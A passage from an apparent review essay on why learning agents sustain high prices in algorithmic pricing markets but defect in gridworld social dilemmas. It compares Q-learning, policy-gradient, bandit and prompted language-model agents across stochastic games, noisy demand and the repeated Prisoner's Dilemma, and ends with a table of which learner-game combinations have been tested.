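A two-player model in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the orchard. In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect which situation they face next. This model has two situations, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous one, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each earns 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If either player defects, the environment degrades. Both players then earn nothing, whatever they do, until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round.

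The players observe only the current situation, not each other's past moves, so neither can punish the other for defecting. Cooperating can still be the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever with a cooperator is worth 40, while defecting once is worth about 16, because the defector gets 5 immediately and then waits an average of 20 rounds for the environment to recover. Against a defector, though, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and doesn't stop the environment from degrading. The changing environment therefore removes greed as a reason to defect but leaves fear. Guo and colleagues also reported fear without greed in Harvest.

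Both universal cooperation and universal defection are therefore stable, and where the players end up depends on how they learn. Geng and colleagues study actor-critic learners, the type of policy gradient agent that Frick used, with an entropy bonus of strength $\eta$. Let $x$ be the probability that a player cooperates in the prosperous situation and $z = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ its preference for cooperating. The learning process then follows

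$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z$$

where $D$ is how much more the player can expect from cooperating than from defecting. The second term pulls every preference back towards an even choice. If both players cooperate with the same probability $x$, these payoffs give

$$D = -1 + \frac{3.6\,x^2}{1.045 - 0.9\,x^2}$$

The $-1$ is the immediate loss from cooperating, and the fraction is the value of keeping the environment prosperous. Solving for the points where learning comes to rest gives these results at the four exploration strengths Geng and colleagues plotted.

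| Exploration strength $\eta$ | How often players end up cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 13% or nearly always, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Nearly always, from any start |
| 3 | About 52% or nearly always, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | About 51%, from any start |

With little exploration, players that begin by mostly defecting continue to do so. Moderate exploration pulls them towards choosing evenly between cooperating and defecting, so even firm defectors cooperate fairly often. The environment then stays prosperous for longer, cooperating becomes more valuable, and the players come to cooperate almost always. Too much exploration makes them behave nearly at random.

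This is good evidence that a changing state doesn't destroy cooperation by itself, since here it is the only thing that sustains cooperation. The result also complicates the second view, that continued exploration undermines high prices by revealing profitable deviations. In this game, a patient player doesn't profit from defecting alone, so more exploration reveals no profitable deviation.

The result is harder to extend to seven players. Without exploration, cooperating earns more than defecting in the two-player game if $x^2$ is above about 0.23, so each player has to cooperate at least 48 per cent of the time. With seven players, if one defection still degrades the environment and average payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes $x^7 > 0.23$, and each player has to cooperate about 81 per cent of the time. Learners that start near random behaviour satisfy the first condition but not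 the second. Harvest is somewhat less strict because players can lose an apple or two without losing the patch, but a single determined defector does severe damage in its Open version.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. Their players choose directly between cooperating and defecting, but when cooperation takes a series of moves, adding randomness to individual moves may not produce that series and may interrupt one that has started. That could be why the entropy bonus in the SocialJax experiments doesn't lead selfish agents to clean the river.

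### Demand that changes, seen and unseen

The state of a market can also change for reasons the firms don't control. In Ye's model, two Q-learning firms sold an identical product, and demand was high or low with equal probability in each period. The firms saw the current demand and last period's prices before choosing among 11 prices from 0 to 5. The monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high.

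In 1986, the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner pointed out that when demand fluctuates, collusion is hardest to sustain during booms, because a firm then gains the most by undercutting its rivals. If firms aren't patient enough, they have to charge less in booms to reduce the temptation to undercut.

Changing demand cost patient firms very little profit in Ye's simulations. In the most common outcome at a discount factor of 0.96, both firms charged a single price in booms and slumps, 2.66 on average. This earned them 81 per cent of the monopoly profit, compared with 85 per cent in markets where demand never changed. The smallest possible price cut was profitable in 17 per cent of cases when demand was low and 31 per cent when it was high.

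Changing demand hurt less patient firms more. At a discount factor of 0.76, the most common pattern was the one Rotemberg and Saloner predicted, with an average price of 2.11 in slumps and 1.05 in booms. Profit was 40 per cent of the monopoly level, against 53 per cent with constant demand. About 55 per cent of forced price cuts were profitable, so threats can't be the only reason these prices stayed up.

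Ye then let only one firm see demand. At 0.76, the average profit fell by 43 per cent, from 3.38 to 1.92. Two firms that both charge 0.5, a one-shot equilibrium on this price grid, would earn about 1.88, so the collusion had almost disappeared. The informed firm had a reason to lower its price in booms, but the other firm couldn't tell this from an ordinary price cut and retaliated. Ye describes the result as price wars that drag prices down in both demand states. At 0.96, the same asymmetry reduced the average profit by only 4 per cent, because patient firms were already charging the same price in booms and slumps, which left the uninformed firm few price changes to misread.

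Profits were slightly higher when neither firm saw demand than when both did, at 7.02 against 6.92 for patient firms. Each firm's profit was then noisy, but it could still see exactly what its rival had charged. So random payoffs lowered profits when one firm's response to them looked like defection to the other, but not on their own. By contrast, agents in the quantity game in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* had to infer each other's behaviour from a noisy market price, and they lost more of their profit gain to random demand.

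### Noise against learners that see only their own profit

Noise does the most damage to high prices when sellers don't observe each other at all. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that each ran experiments as if they had no competitor. Such an agent is a bandit, a learner with a set of actions and no state. Theirs used the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, whose basic form gives each price $k$ the index

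$$I_k = \bar{\pi}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}_k$ is the average profit that price has earned, $n_k$ is the number of times the seller has charged it and $t$ is the current period. The seller always charges the price with the highest index. Prices it has rarely tried get a bonus, so it explores, but it never rolls dice to do so.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma without noise, both agents try each action once in the first two rounds. If they do so in the same order, each records 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If they go in opposite orders, each records 0 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Either way their records are identical, so they choose the same action as each other from round three on. Defecting then always yields 1 and cooperating always yields 3, and any early payoffs of 0 and 4 count for less and less in the averages. Hansen and colleagues prove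 that with two prices, noise-free profits and this rule, the share of periods in which either seller charges the low price shrinks to zero.

Random variation in each seller's profit breaks this lockstep. The two records diverge, so the sellers try prices at different times and each learns what happens when it undercuts alone. To measure the effect, Hansen and colleagues simulated a market with linear demand, a Nash price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They ran 500 simulations of 2 million periods at each noise level and recorded the prices of the last 1,000 periods. The price indices below are calculated from the median prices.

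| Largest random change in a period's profit | Median price | Price index | Runs in which the two prices ended within 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 3% |
| ±5 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 4% |
| ±2.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 7% |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 54% |
| ±0.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 64% |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 69% |

Noise can remove high prices, but only when it is very large. Each seller earns about 0.14 per period at the Nash price and 0.19 at the monopoly price. Random changes in profit of up to 1, several times the profit, still left prices more than halfway to the monopoly level. Prices came close to competitive only when the noise exceeded ten times the profit. At the highest noise level, even a single owner of both products using the same algorithm reached a median price of only 0.66, so noise lowers prices partly by making learning harder, even without a competitor.

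Other disturbances to the agents' lockstep make collusion less likely without ruling it out. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) ran UCB agents on Prisoner's Dilemmas with randomly drawn payoffs and set the two agents to explore by different amounts. About 41 per cent of the games still ended in cooperation. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, about 38 per cent did. In a market with 100 possible prices, UCB sellers ended at the highest price when there was no noise, but their prices were scattered when demand was noisy.

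Hansen and colleagues examined 830 popular products on Amazon, using variation in new reviews as a proxy for variation in demand. Where demand varied least, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This pattern fits the mechanism but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were. In a preliminary draft, *Too Noisy to Collude?*, Zhang (2025) proposes that regulators use the effect by lowering the quality of the data that pricing algorithms learn from.

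### Randomness in the gridworlds

The Hansen result explains little about Harvest. In the pricing game, noise lowers prices because it breaks the lockstep between two identical deterministic learners. Gridworld agents are never in lockstep, because they stand in different places, see different tiles and draw their actions at random throughout training. Random apple growth can't remove coordination that the agents' own random moves would already prevent.

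The randomness in apple regrowth is also mild by comparison. In the patch described above, ten empty tiles next to three apples produce about 10 new apples in 40 steps, give or take 3. With two apples left, the patch produces about 2, give or take 1.5. A player that stayed nearby could notice the difference within 40 steps. Linking the difference to an apple that somebody ate much earlier is harder, but more because of delay and limited vision than because of chance.

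Results from Coins count against depletion as the main explanation. Selfish agents take each other's coins even though taking a coin doesn't reduce the supply of new ones and the other player loses its 2 points immediately. The risk of depletion doesn't always lead to defection either. The small selfish groups that Willis and colleagues trained kept the Harvest orchard alive, although apples there appear at random and an overharvested patch is slow to recover. Depletion seems to make cooperation in a large group more fragile.

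A less obvious source of noise is the training procedure. Friedrich and colleagues' market involves no chance, but PPO agents sample their prices from learned probabilities, so two episodes between the same agents differ. When they made each update draw on many parallel episodes, the agents moved quickly to competitive prices and stayed there. They suggest that so many varying episodes hide the rival's underlying policy, so the agents learn the competitive best response. Researchers commonly run environments in parallel to speed up training on graphics processors, the hardware SocialJax was written for. Some of the defection in gridworlds could therefore come from how the agents collect their experience, even if the rules and payoffs stay the same.

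## Does the learning algorithm explain the difference?

The pricing and gridworld studies differ in their learning algorithms as well as their games. Calvano and colleagues' tabular Q-learners eventually stop exploring, while Guo and colleagues' PPO agents never do. Leibo and colleagues' deep Q-learners fall in between, since they learn values as the pricing agents do but keep exploring. The contrast between high prices and stripped orchards could therefore come mostly from the learners rather than the games.

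To test whether the learning algorithm explains the difference, researchers have to hold the game fixed and change the learner. They have done this several times in pricing markets and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which the pricing and gridworld literatures both use as a simplified model of their problem.

### Policy gradients in the pricing duopoly

The most direct comparison of learning algorithms comes from Arslan and colleagues. They first built a pricing agent from a small language model that learned by policy gradient alone, and it never colluded in any configuration they tried. To find out why, they removed the language model and used policy gradient to train a simple table of action probabilities, giving it last period's prices directly. They then tested 265 trained pairs of agents from 18 configurations. They counted a pair as collusive if its profit gain exceeded 0.6, the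 two firms' gains were within 0.3 of each other, and the rival usually answered a forced price cut by cutting its own price and then raising it again. None of the 265 pairs met these criteria, whereas Q-learning on the same table did produce collusive pairs.

This definition is demanding. In the main experiment, where agents set prices from a Q-table, only 54 of the 320 tests with visible rivals met it (about 17 per cent). At that rate, 265 tests would yield about 45 collusive pairs, so finding none is a real difference, though pairs from the same configuration probably resemble each other. Arslan and colleagues limit the claim to the amount of training and the configurations they used.

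They also tested whether policy-gradient agents could maintain collusion without having to discover it, by installing a collusive strategy and letting the agents continue learning. Nearly deterministic agents kept the strategy in all 80 tests, while agents that behaved more randomly lost it in all five runs. The language model trained by policy gradient lost it within 250 rounds. So policy-gradient learners can represent collusion, and can maintain it if they rarely act at random, but they didn't find it by themselves in these experiments.

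In the main experiment, the Q-table normally outweighs the attached language model, which learns by policy gradient. When Arslan and colleagues reduced the table's weight, the policy-gradient component overrode the table in 49 per cent of the settled positions they tested. The profit gain of permanent partners with visible prices fell from about 0.67 to 0.40, roughly the starting level of untrained agents. With the policy-gradient component alone, the gain was 0.18.

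Algorithms other than Q-learning can also collude. Policy-gradient learners reached high prices in Frick's experiments, and in Friedrich and colleagues' market with limited stock, PPO agents colluded more than deep Q-networks did, unless they learned from many parallel episodes.

The algorithm's name therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome. Frick's soft actor-critic agents reuse stored experience, as Q-learning can, while Arslan and colleagues' policy-gradient agents learn only from their latest experience. This may partly explain the different results, but the agents also differ in their networks, price ranges and training time.

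### Learners that don't look ahead

The threat of a price war can deter an agent only if that agent values the future. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a large class of learners without this foresight ends up pricing competitively. They wanted to explain why two standard algorithms, Multiplicative Weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader, reached the Nash price in the same duopoly where Q-learners collude.

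Both algorithms minimise external regret, so in the long run they earn on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Nisan and Zerah show that this property alone doesn't prevent collusion. In a version of the duopoly where every customer must buy from one of the two firms, regret-minimising agents can reach arbitrarily high prices, because they can vary their prices together so that no fixed price would have done better.

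The property that does rule out collusion is stricter. Let $r^s(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $s$, given what the rival did. After $t$ rounds, action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by another action $a'$ if

$$\big|\{\,s \le t : r^s(a) \ge r^s(a')\,\}\big| \le \delta t$$

In words, $a$ has done at least as well as $a'$ in no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such an action in the long run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection always dominates cooperation, so these learners almost never cooperate in the long run.

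In the duopoly, the argument takes several steps. Neither firm can charge more than 1.97, the highest price on Calvano and colleagues' grid. Under the demand formula, the best reply to 1.97 is about 1.68, and the best reply to any lower price is lower. A firm therefore earns more at 1.68 than at any higher price, whatever its rival charges, so domination-avoiding agents stop using the higher prices, including 1.78, where the Q-learners often settle. With 1.68 as the new maximum, the best reply is about 1.56, so the agents stop using prices above 1.56 too. The next maximum is 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down towards the Nash price of 1.473. A similar argument removes prices that are too low.

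Nisan and Zerah prove that the agents end up within two grid steps of the Nash price in almost every period. With 15 prices, this means a price of at most about 1.55, or a price index of at most about 0.17.

The result also holds for agents with memory. If a domination-avoiding algorithm runs a separate copy of itself for each possible pair of last prices, the combined agent is still domination-avoiding. So an agent can see its rival's last price, respond to it and still be unable to collude. According to Nisan and Zerah, the theorem doesn't apply to Q-learners because they add the expected value of future periods to today's profit, so they can reject a price cut that would raise today's profit.

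Agents without foresight can also fall outside the theorem. Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents have a discount factor of 0, yet they settle on prices even though a slightly lower price would earn more in every period. They fail the definition because they don't know what the lower price would earn. The theorem's condition therefore covers both main explanations of high prices, since an agent can keep a dominated price because it expects retaliation or because its information is out of date.

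The theorem is harder to apply to gridworlds. PPO agents look ahead, but only to the end of the episode. Without any lookahead they would never clean the river, because cleaning earns no immediate reward. But if we treat a whole episode as one round and a whole policy as one action, they have no reason to give up reward in one round to get more in the next. In Coins, a policy of taking every coin earns more than one of leaving the partner's coins, against any partner that doesn't react. In this framing, the gridworld agents resemble Nisan and Zerah's learners more than they resemble Calvano and colleagues' agents.

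### Bandits in pricing markets

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) compares simpler learners across three models of demand. It tests bandits, which learn only from their own profits. One of its markets uses Calvano and colleagues' demand formula with 21 prices between 1.00 and 2.00. Each experiment consists of ten runs of 250,000 periods.

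Their four main algorithms explore in different ways. The $\varepsilon$-greedy agent occasionally picks a price at random, as the Q-learners do. Thompson sampling randomly samples a profit for each price from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest sample. Exp3 picks prices at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated profits. UCB, the rule that Hansen and colleagues studied, is almost deterministic.

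Bichler and colleagues found that pairs of UCB agents kept prices well above the competitive level. The only other learner that sustained high prices was Q-learning, which they included as a benchmark. The remaining algorithms priced close to Nash, and so did nearly all pairs of different algorithms, including those with one UCB agent. With more than three sellers, even identical UCB agents set much lower prices.

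They also prove convergence for mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. Nisan and Zerah show that all mean-based algorithms are domination-avoiding. In the three demand models, mean-based agents end up at the Nash price or next to it.

These results suggest that two firms are unlikely to collude if they use different ordinary bandit algorithms. The results don't show that Q-learning reaches high prices because it stores values in a table, since a bandit also stores one value per price. Unlike bandits, Q-learners look ahead and remember the last prices, and they update their values differently.

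### How random the learner stays

Douglas and colleagues studied how the amount of randomness in bandit algorithms affects their long-run behavior in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that two identical agents that choose without randomness always learn to cooperate. Two agents that explore at a constant rate never learn to cooperate if each estimates an action's value by its average payoff so far. Agents whose exploration dies out sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect.

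The explanation is how often the two agents happen to choose the same action. Scale the payoffs so that a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0, and let $\beta$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation and $\gamma$ the payoff for mutual defection. Among the rounds in which an agent cooperated, let $\xi_H$ be the fraction in which the other agent did too. Among those in which it defected, let $\xi_L$ be the fraction in which the other also defected. The average payoff from cooperating is $\beta\xi_H$, and the average payoff from defecting is $1 - (1-\gamma)\xi_L$. Cooperating looks better if

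$$\beta\,\xi_H + (1-\gamma)\,\xi_L > 1$$

In the earlier example with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 0.75 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, so cooperating looks better only if $\xi_H$ and $\xi_L$ add up to more than 4/3. If the agents choose independently, $\xi_H$ is the probability that the other agent cooperates and $\xi_L$ the probability that it defects, so they add up to 1 and defecting looks better. If the agents always choose the same action, the sum is 2 and cooperating looks better.

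Longer random exploration therefore makes bandits less cooperative. Douglas and colleagues consider agents that choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the action with the higher average payoff. After one random round, both agents commit to cooperation a quarter of the time. With the payoffs in the example, their approximation implies that this probability falls by almost two thirds for every 18 extra random rounds.

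Banchio and Mantegazza's agents also explored at a constant rate, yet they cooperated most of the time. This may be because they used a fixed learning rate, while the bandits used averages. An agent that averages moves its estimate $1/n$ of the way toward the new reward on an action's $n$th try, so rarely chosen actions get larger updates. The larger size roughly makes up for the lower frequency. Averaging therefore brings bandits close to updating all actions at equal speed, and Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears under equal-speed updating. A fixed learning rate does not compensate for infrequent updates.

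### Q-learners that never stop exploring

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, argue that firms in real markets would have to keep exploring because demand and competitors change. They simulated Q-learners with constant exploration and learning rates that remember the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such agents never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time the agents spent on each strategy.

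The simulations covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points for each and 200 million rounds per run. The exploration and learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.2. With some payoffs the agents mostly played cooperative strategies, including Pavlov, and with others they mostly defected. Grim trigger almost never appeared.

Meylahn and Schäfer also derived a rule for predicting the outcome. An agent abandons a strategy when random events reverse the order of two values in its table, and this is most likely in the state where the two values are closest. They calculated that smallest gap for Pavlov and for always defecting. Pavlov has the larger gap if the discount factor exceeds

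$$\delta^c = \frac{2\,[(T-R)+(P-S)]}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P) - \varepsilon\,(R+T-P-S)\,]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate. If exploration is very rare, this is close to greed plus fear, $(T-R)+(P-S)$, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation, $R-P$. The table below applies the formula to games from earlier sections. Discount factors are always below 1, so a value of 1 or more means that defection should dominate however patient the agents are.

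| Game | Required discount factor, very rare exploration | Exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 4, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Duopoly with only the monopoly and Nash prices | 1.19 | 1.58 |
| Duopoly with only 1.78 and the Nash price | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Banchio and Mantegazza's pool game, $g = 1.8$ | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In the first game, Pavlov is an equilibrium for any discount factor above 1/2, but the formula predicts that agents that keep exploring will spend most of their time defecting. In the duopoly, the prediction depends on which high price the firms use. At a price of 1.78, where Calvano and colleagues' agents often settle, cooperation should survive very rare exploration. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the required discount factor is close to the agents' actual 0.95, so the formula does not clearly predict either outcome.

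These predictions are rough. The real duopoly has 15 prices, and Meylahn and Schäfer found that their rule became less accurate as the discount factor approached 0.85, the highest value they tested. The rule was good at predicting whether the agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would mostly cooperate, because agents that left mutual defection often took turns exploiting each other.

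Whether exploration continues therefore affects the outcome but doesn't determine it. A tabular Q-learner can cooperate for long periods while exploring if the temptation and the fear are small relative to the gain. In the pricing duopoly, Arslan and colleagues tested a variant in which exploration never fell below a minimum. The benefit of keeping one partner fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the intervals overlapped, so the test is inconclusive.

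The same ratio, greed plus fear divided by the gain from cooperating, may explain a result from public procurement. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (2024) models an auction where the lowest bid wins the contract. Two equal firms share the contract if they bid the same, and a firm that is alone in inflating its bid earns nothing. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi tested several multi-agent learning methods in this game and found that the lowest-bid rule is generally resistant to tacit coordination.

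Suppose both firms earn 0.5 each at a fair price and 0.75 each if they inflate their bids by half, while a firm that bids fairly against an inflated bid earns 1. Greed is then 0.25, fear is 0.5 and the gain from cooperating is 0.25, which gives a ratio of 3. The ratio is above 1 for any inflated bid that leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Meylahn and Schäfer's rule is for tabular Q-learners and doesn't strictly apply to the other methods, but in this market a single uncooperative bid leaves the other firm with nothing, which would make coordination fragile for any learner.

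### Policy gradients in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two policy-gradient learners without memory move steadily towards defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 4, 0 and 1. If one cooperates with probability $x$ and its partner with probability $y$, its expected payoff is $1 + 3y - x$. Raising $x$ therefore lowers its payoff at the same rate whatever the partner does.

Q-learners with the same payoffs can return to cooperation, as in the earlier example, because they keep an old value for it. A policy-gradient agent stores no value for each action. It compares each payoff with its expected payoff, which is 1 after a long spell of mutual defection. Defecting then earns what the agent expects, so the update no longer discourages it, while cooperating alone earns 0 and becomes even less likely. This is probably why the coupling that helps Q-learners doesn't return policy-gradient agents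 to cooperation.

Agents with memory could learn to reciprocate, but they rarely do so by following their own payoff gradient. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made this difficulty well known. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting, while learners that accounted for how their own behaviour would change the partner's next learning step could reach reciprocal cooperation.

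In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show when a payoff gradient points towards cooperation. In their model, a player cooperates with probability $p$ if its partner just cooperated and with probability $q$ if its partner just defected. The difference $r = p - q$ measures how strongly the player reciprocates. Tit-for-tat has $r = 1$, while a player that ignores its partner has $r = 0$.

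Cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives its partner a benefit $b$. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction $x_1$ of the rounds, player 2 cooperates in a fraction $q_2 + r_2 x_1$. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

$$b\,(q_2 + r_2 x_1) - c\,x_1$$

A player gains from cooperating more often only if its partner's reciprocity, $r_2$, exceeds $c/b$. In the example with payoffs 3, 4, 0 and 1, $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1, so the threshold is 1/3. If both players start with $p$ and $q$ drawn at random, the chance that a given player's reciprocity exceeds the threshold is about 22 per cent, and the chance that both players' does is about 5 per cent. Most pairs therefore start with at least one player learning to cooperate less.

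Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that each played against all the others. When all had the same learning rate, they ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied widely, they ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. In both cases, the agents first became unforgiving. With varied learning rates, some slow learners were still reciprocating strongly at that point, so the rest of the population could gain by cooperating with them.

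Small random errors in the learning steps also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair with the same errors still defected. With only ten agents, varied learning rates produced mixed results. The effect depends on having many learners, and the gridworlds have at most seven. The gridworld players also usually share the same training settings, so they resemble Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform population more than the varied one.

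Two other features of the model limit the comparison. Its agents calculate their payoff gradients exactly, while PPO estimates them from samples. The model's agents also adjust only two numbers, whereas a gridworld agent has to discover reciprocity through a long series of moves. Both differences probably make reciprocity harder for PPO agents to learn.

By analogy with the model, an agent in Coins should learn restraint only if its partner's behaviour depends enough on its own. Researchers could measure this dependence by making one agent spare its partner's coins and counting how many more of that agent's coins the partner then spares. If the condition $b\,r_2 > c$ carries over, an agent that gives up 1 point to save its partner 2 would need the partner to spare more than one extra coin for every two the agent spares.

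### Language models that nobody trained for the game

If the contrast came only from the training rules, it should disappear among agents that use neither rule, such as prompted language models. These models choose actions from a text description of the situation, without being trained on the game.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that prompted models set prices above the competitive level in a duopoly like Calvano and colleagues'. According to Arslan and colleagues, each model's price followed its rival's previous price in a way that Fish and colleagues interpreted as reward and punishment. *OpenSocialJax* reports free-riding among language-model agents in its five-player version of the gridworld Clean Up. Both high prices and free-riding can therefore occur without Q-learning or PPO, which suggests that the games themselves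 explain part of the difference.

But the models' results vary widely. The table gives profit gains over the last 100 of 500 rounds in Arslan and colleagues' experiment, in which untrained models all received the same prompt. Random pricing would give a profit gain of 0.38.

| Model | Same partner throughout | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 to 0.48 | About 0.04 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |
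| Mistral 7B | About 0.97 | About 0.98 |

The Qwen model with a permanent partner priced only slightly higher than an agent choosing at random. Part of its disadvantage with new partners came from the prompt, which mixed results from several rivals in one record. When the record contained only rounds with the current partner, the rematched agents' gain rose to 0.25. Arslan and colleagues did not test whether the Mistral model responded to the market, so it may choose prices near the monopoly level regardless of the market.

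Language models, unlike the other agents, have also been trained on text about price wars, cartels, free-riders and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prompt that mentions firms and profits may lead a model to draw on advice against undercutting, while a prompt about a shared river may lead it to draw on discussions of free-riding. High prices from such a model could therefore reflect what people have written about markets rather than a strategy derived from the payoffs. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the same models both games with neutral names and unfamiliar payoffs, and by checking whether the models' choices change when the payoffs do.

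### Which combinations have been run

The table below summarises the combinations of learner and game in the studies discussed so far. A dash means that none of these studies ran that combination.

| Learner | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Pricing market | Gridworld dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning, exploration fades | Bertrand and colleagues: less exploration made cooperation more likely | Calvano and colleagues: high prices | – |
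| Tabular Q-learning, constant exploration | Meylahn and Schäfer: mostly cooperation or mostly defection, depending on the payoffs | Arslan and colleagues: one variant, inconclusive | – |
| Deep Q-network | Bertrand and colleagues: two copies of one network learned Pavlov | Friedrich and colleagues: modest collusion with limited stock | Leibo and colleagues: aggression when apples were scarce |
| Policy gradient, including PPO | Wolfe and Plotkin: isolated pairs defected | Arslan and colleagues: near-competitive prices; Frick: PPO above 80 per cent | Guo and colleagues: defection |
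| Bandit without memory | Douglas and colleagues: depends on how random the agents are | Bichler and colleagues: competitive, except for pairs of UCB agents | – |
| Prompted language model | – | Fish and colleagues: high prices | *OpenSocialJax*: free-riding |

Researchers have tried both deep Q-networks and policy-gradient agents in all three kinds of game. Deep Q-networks colluded in the market and became aggressive in Gathering, so a switch from Q-learning to PPO can't fully explain why agents defect in gridworlds. But the deep Q-networks stopped exploring in the market and not in Gathering. Researchers could swap the two exploration schedules to see whether the outcomes change.

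The missing combination, tabular Q-learning in a gridworld, could be tested in a game much smaller than Melting Pot. A version of Coins on a 3 × 3 board has nine positions for each player, nine for the coin and two possible colours, so it has at most 1,458 states. With four movement actions, the table has 5,832 cells, fewer than twice as many as in the pricing duopoly. Recording who took the last coin, and whose colour it was, would multiply that by four, but a Q-learner could still fill the table in a few million steps. PPO agents could play the same game, with and without an entropy bonus. If the Q-learners left each other's coins alone and the PPO agents didn't, the learning algorithm would explain much of the contrast. If both took every coin, the contrast would have to come from the game.
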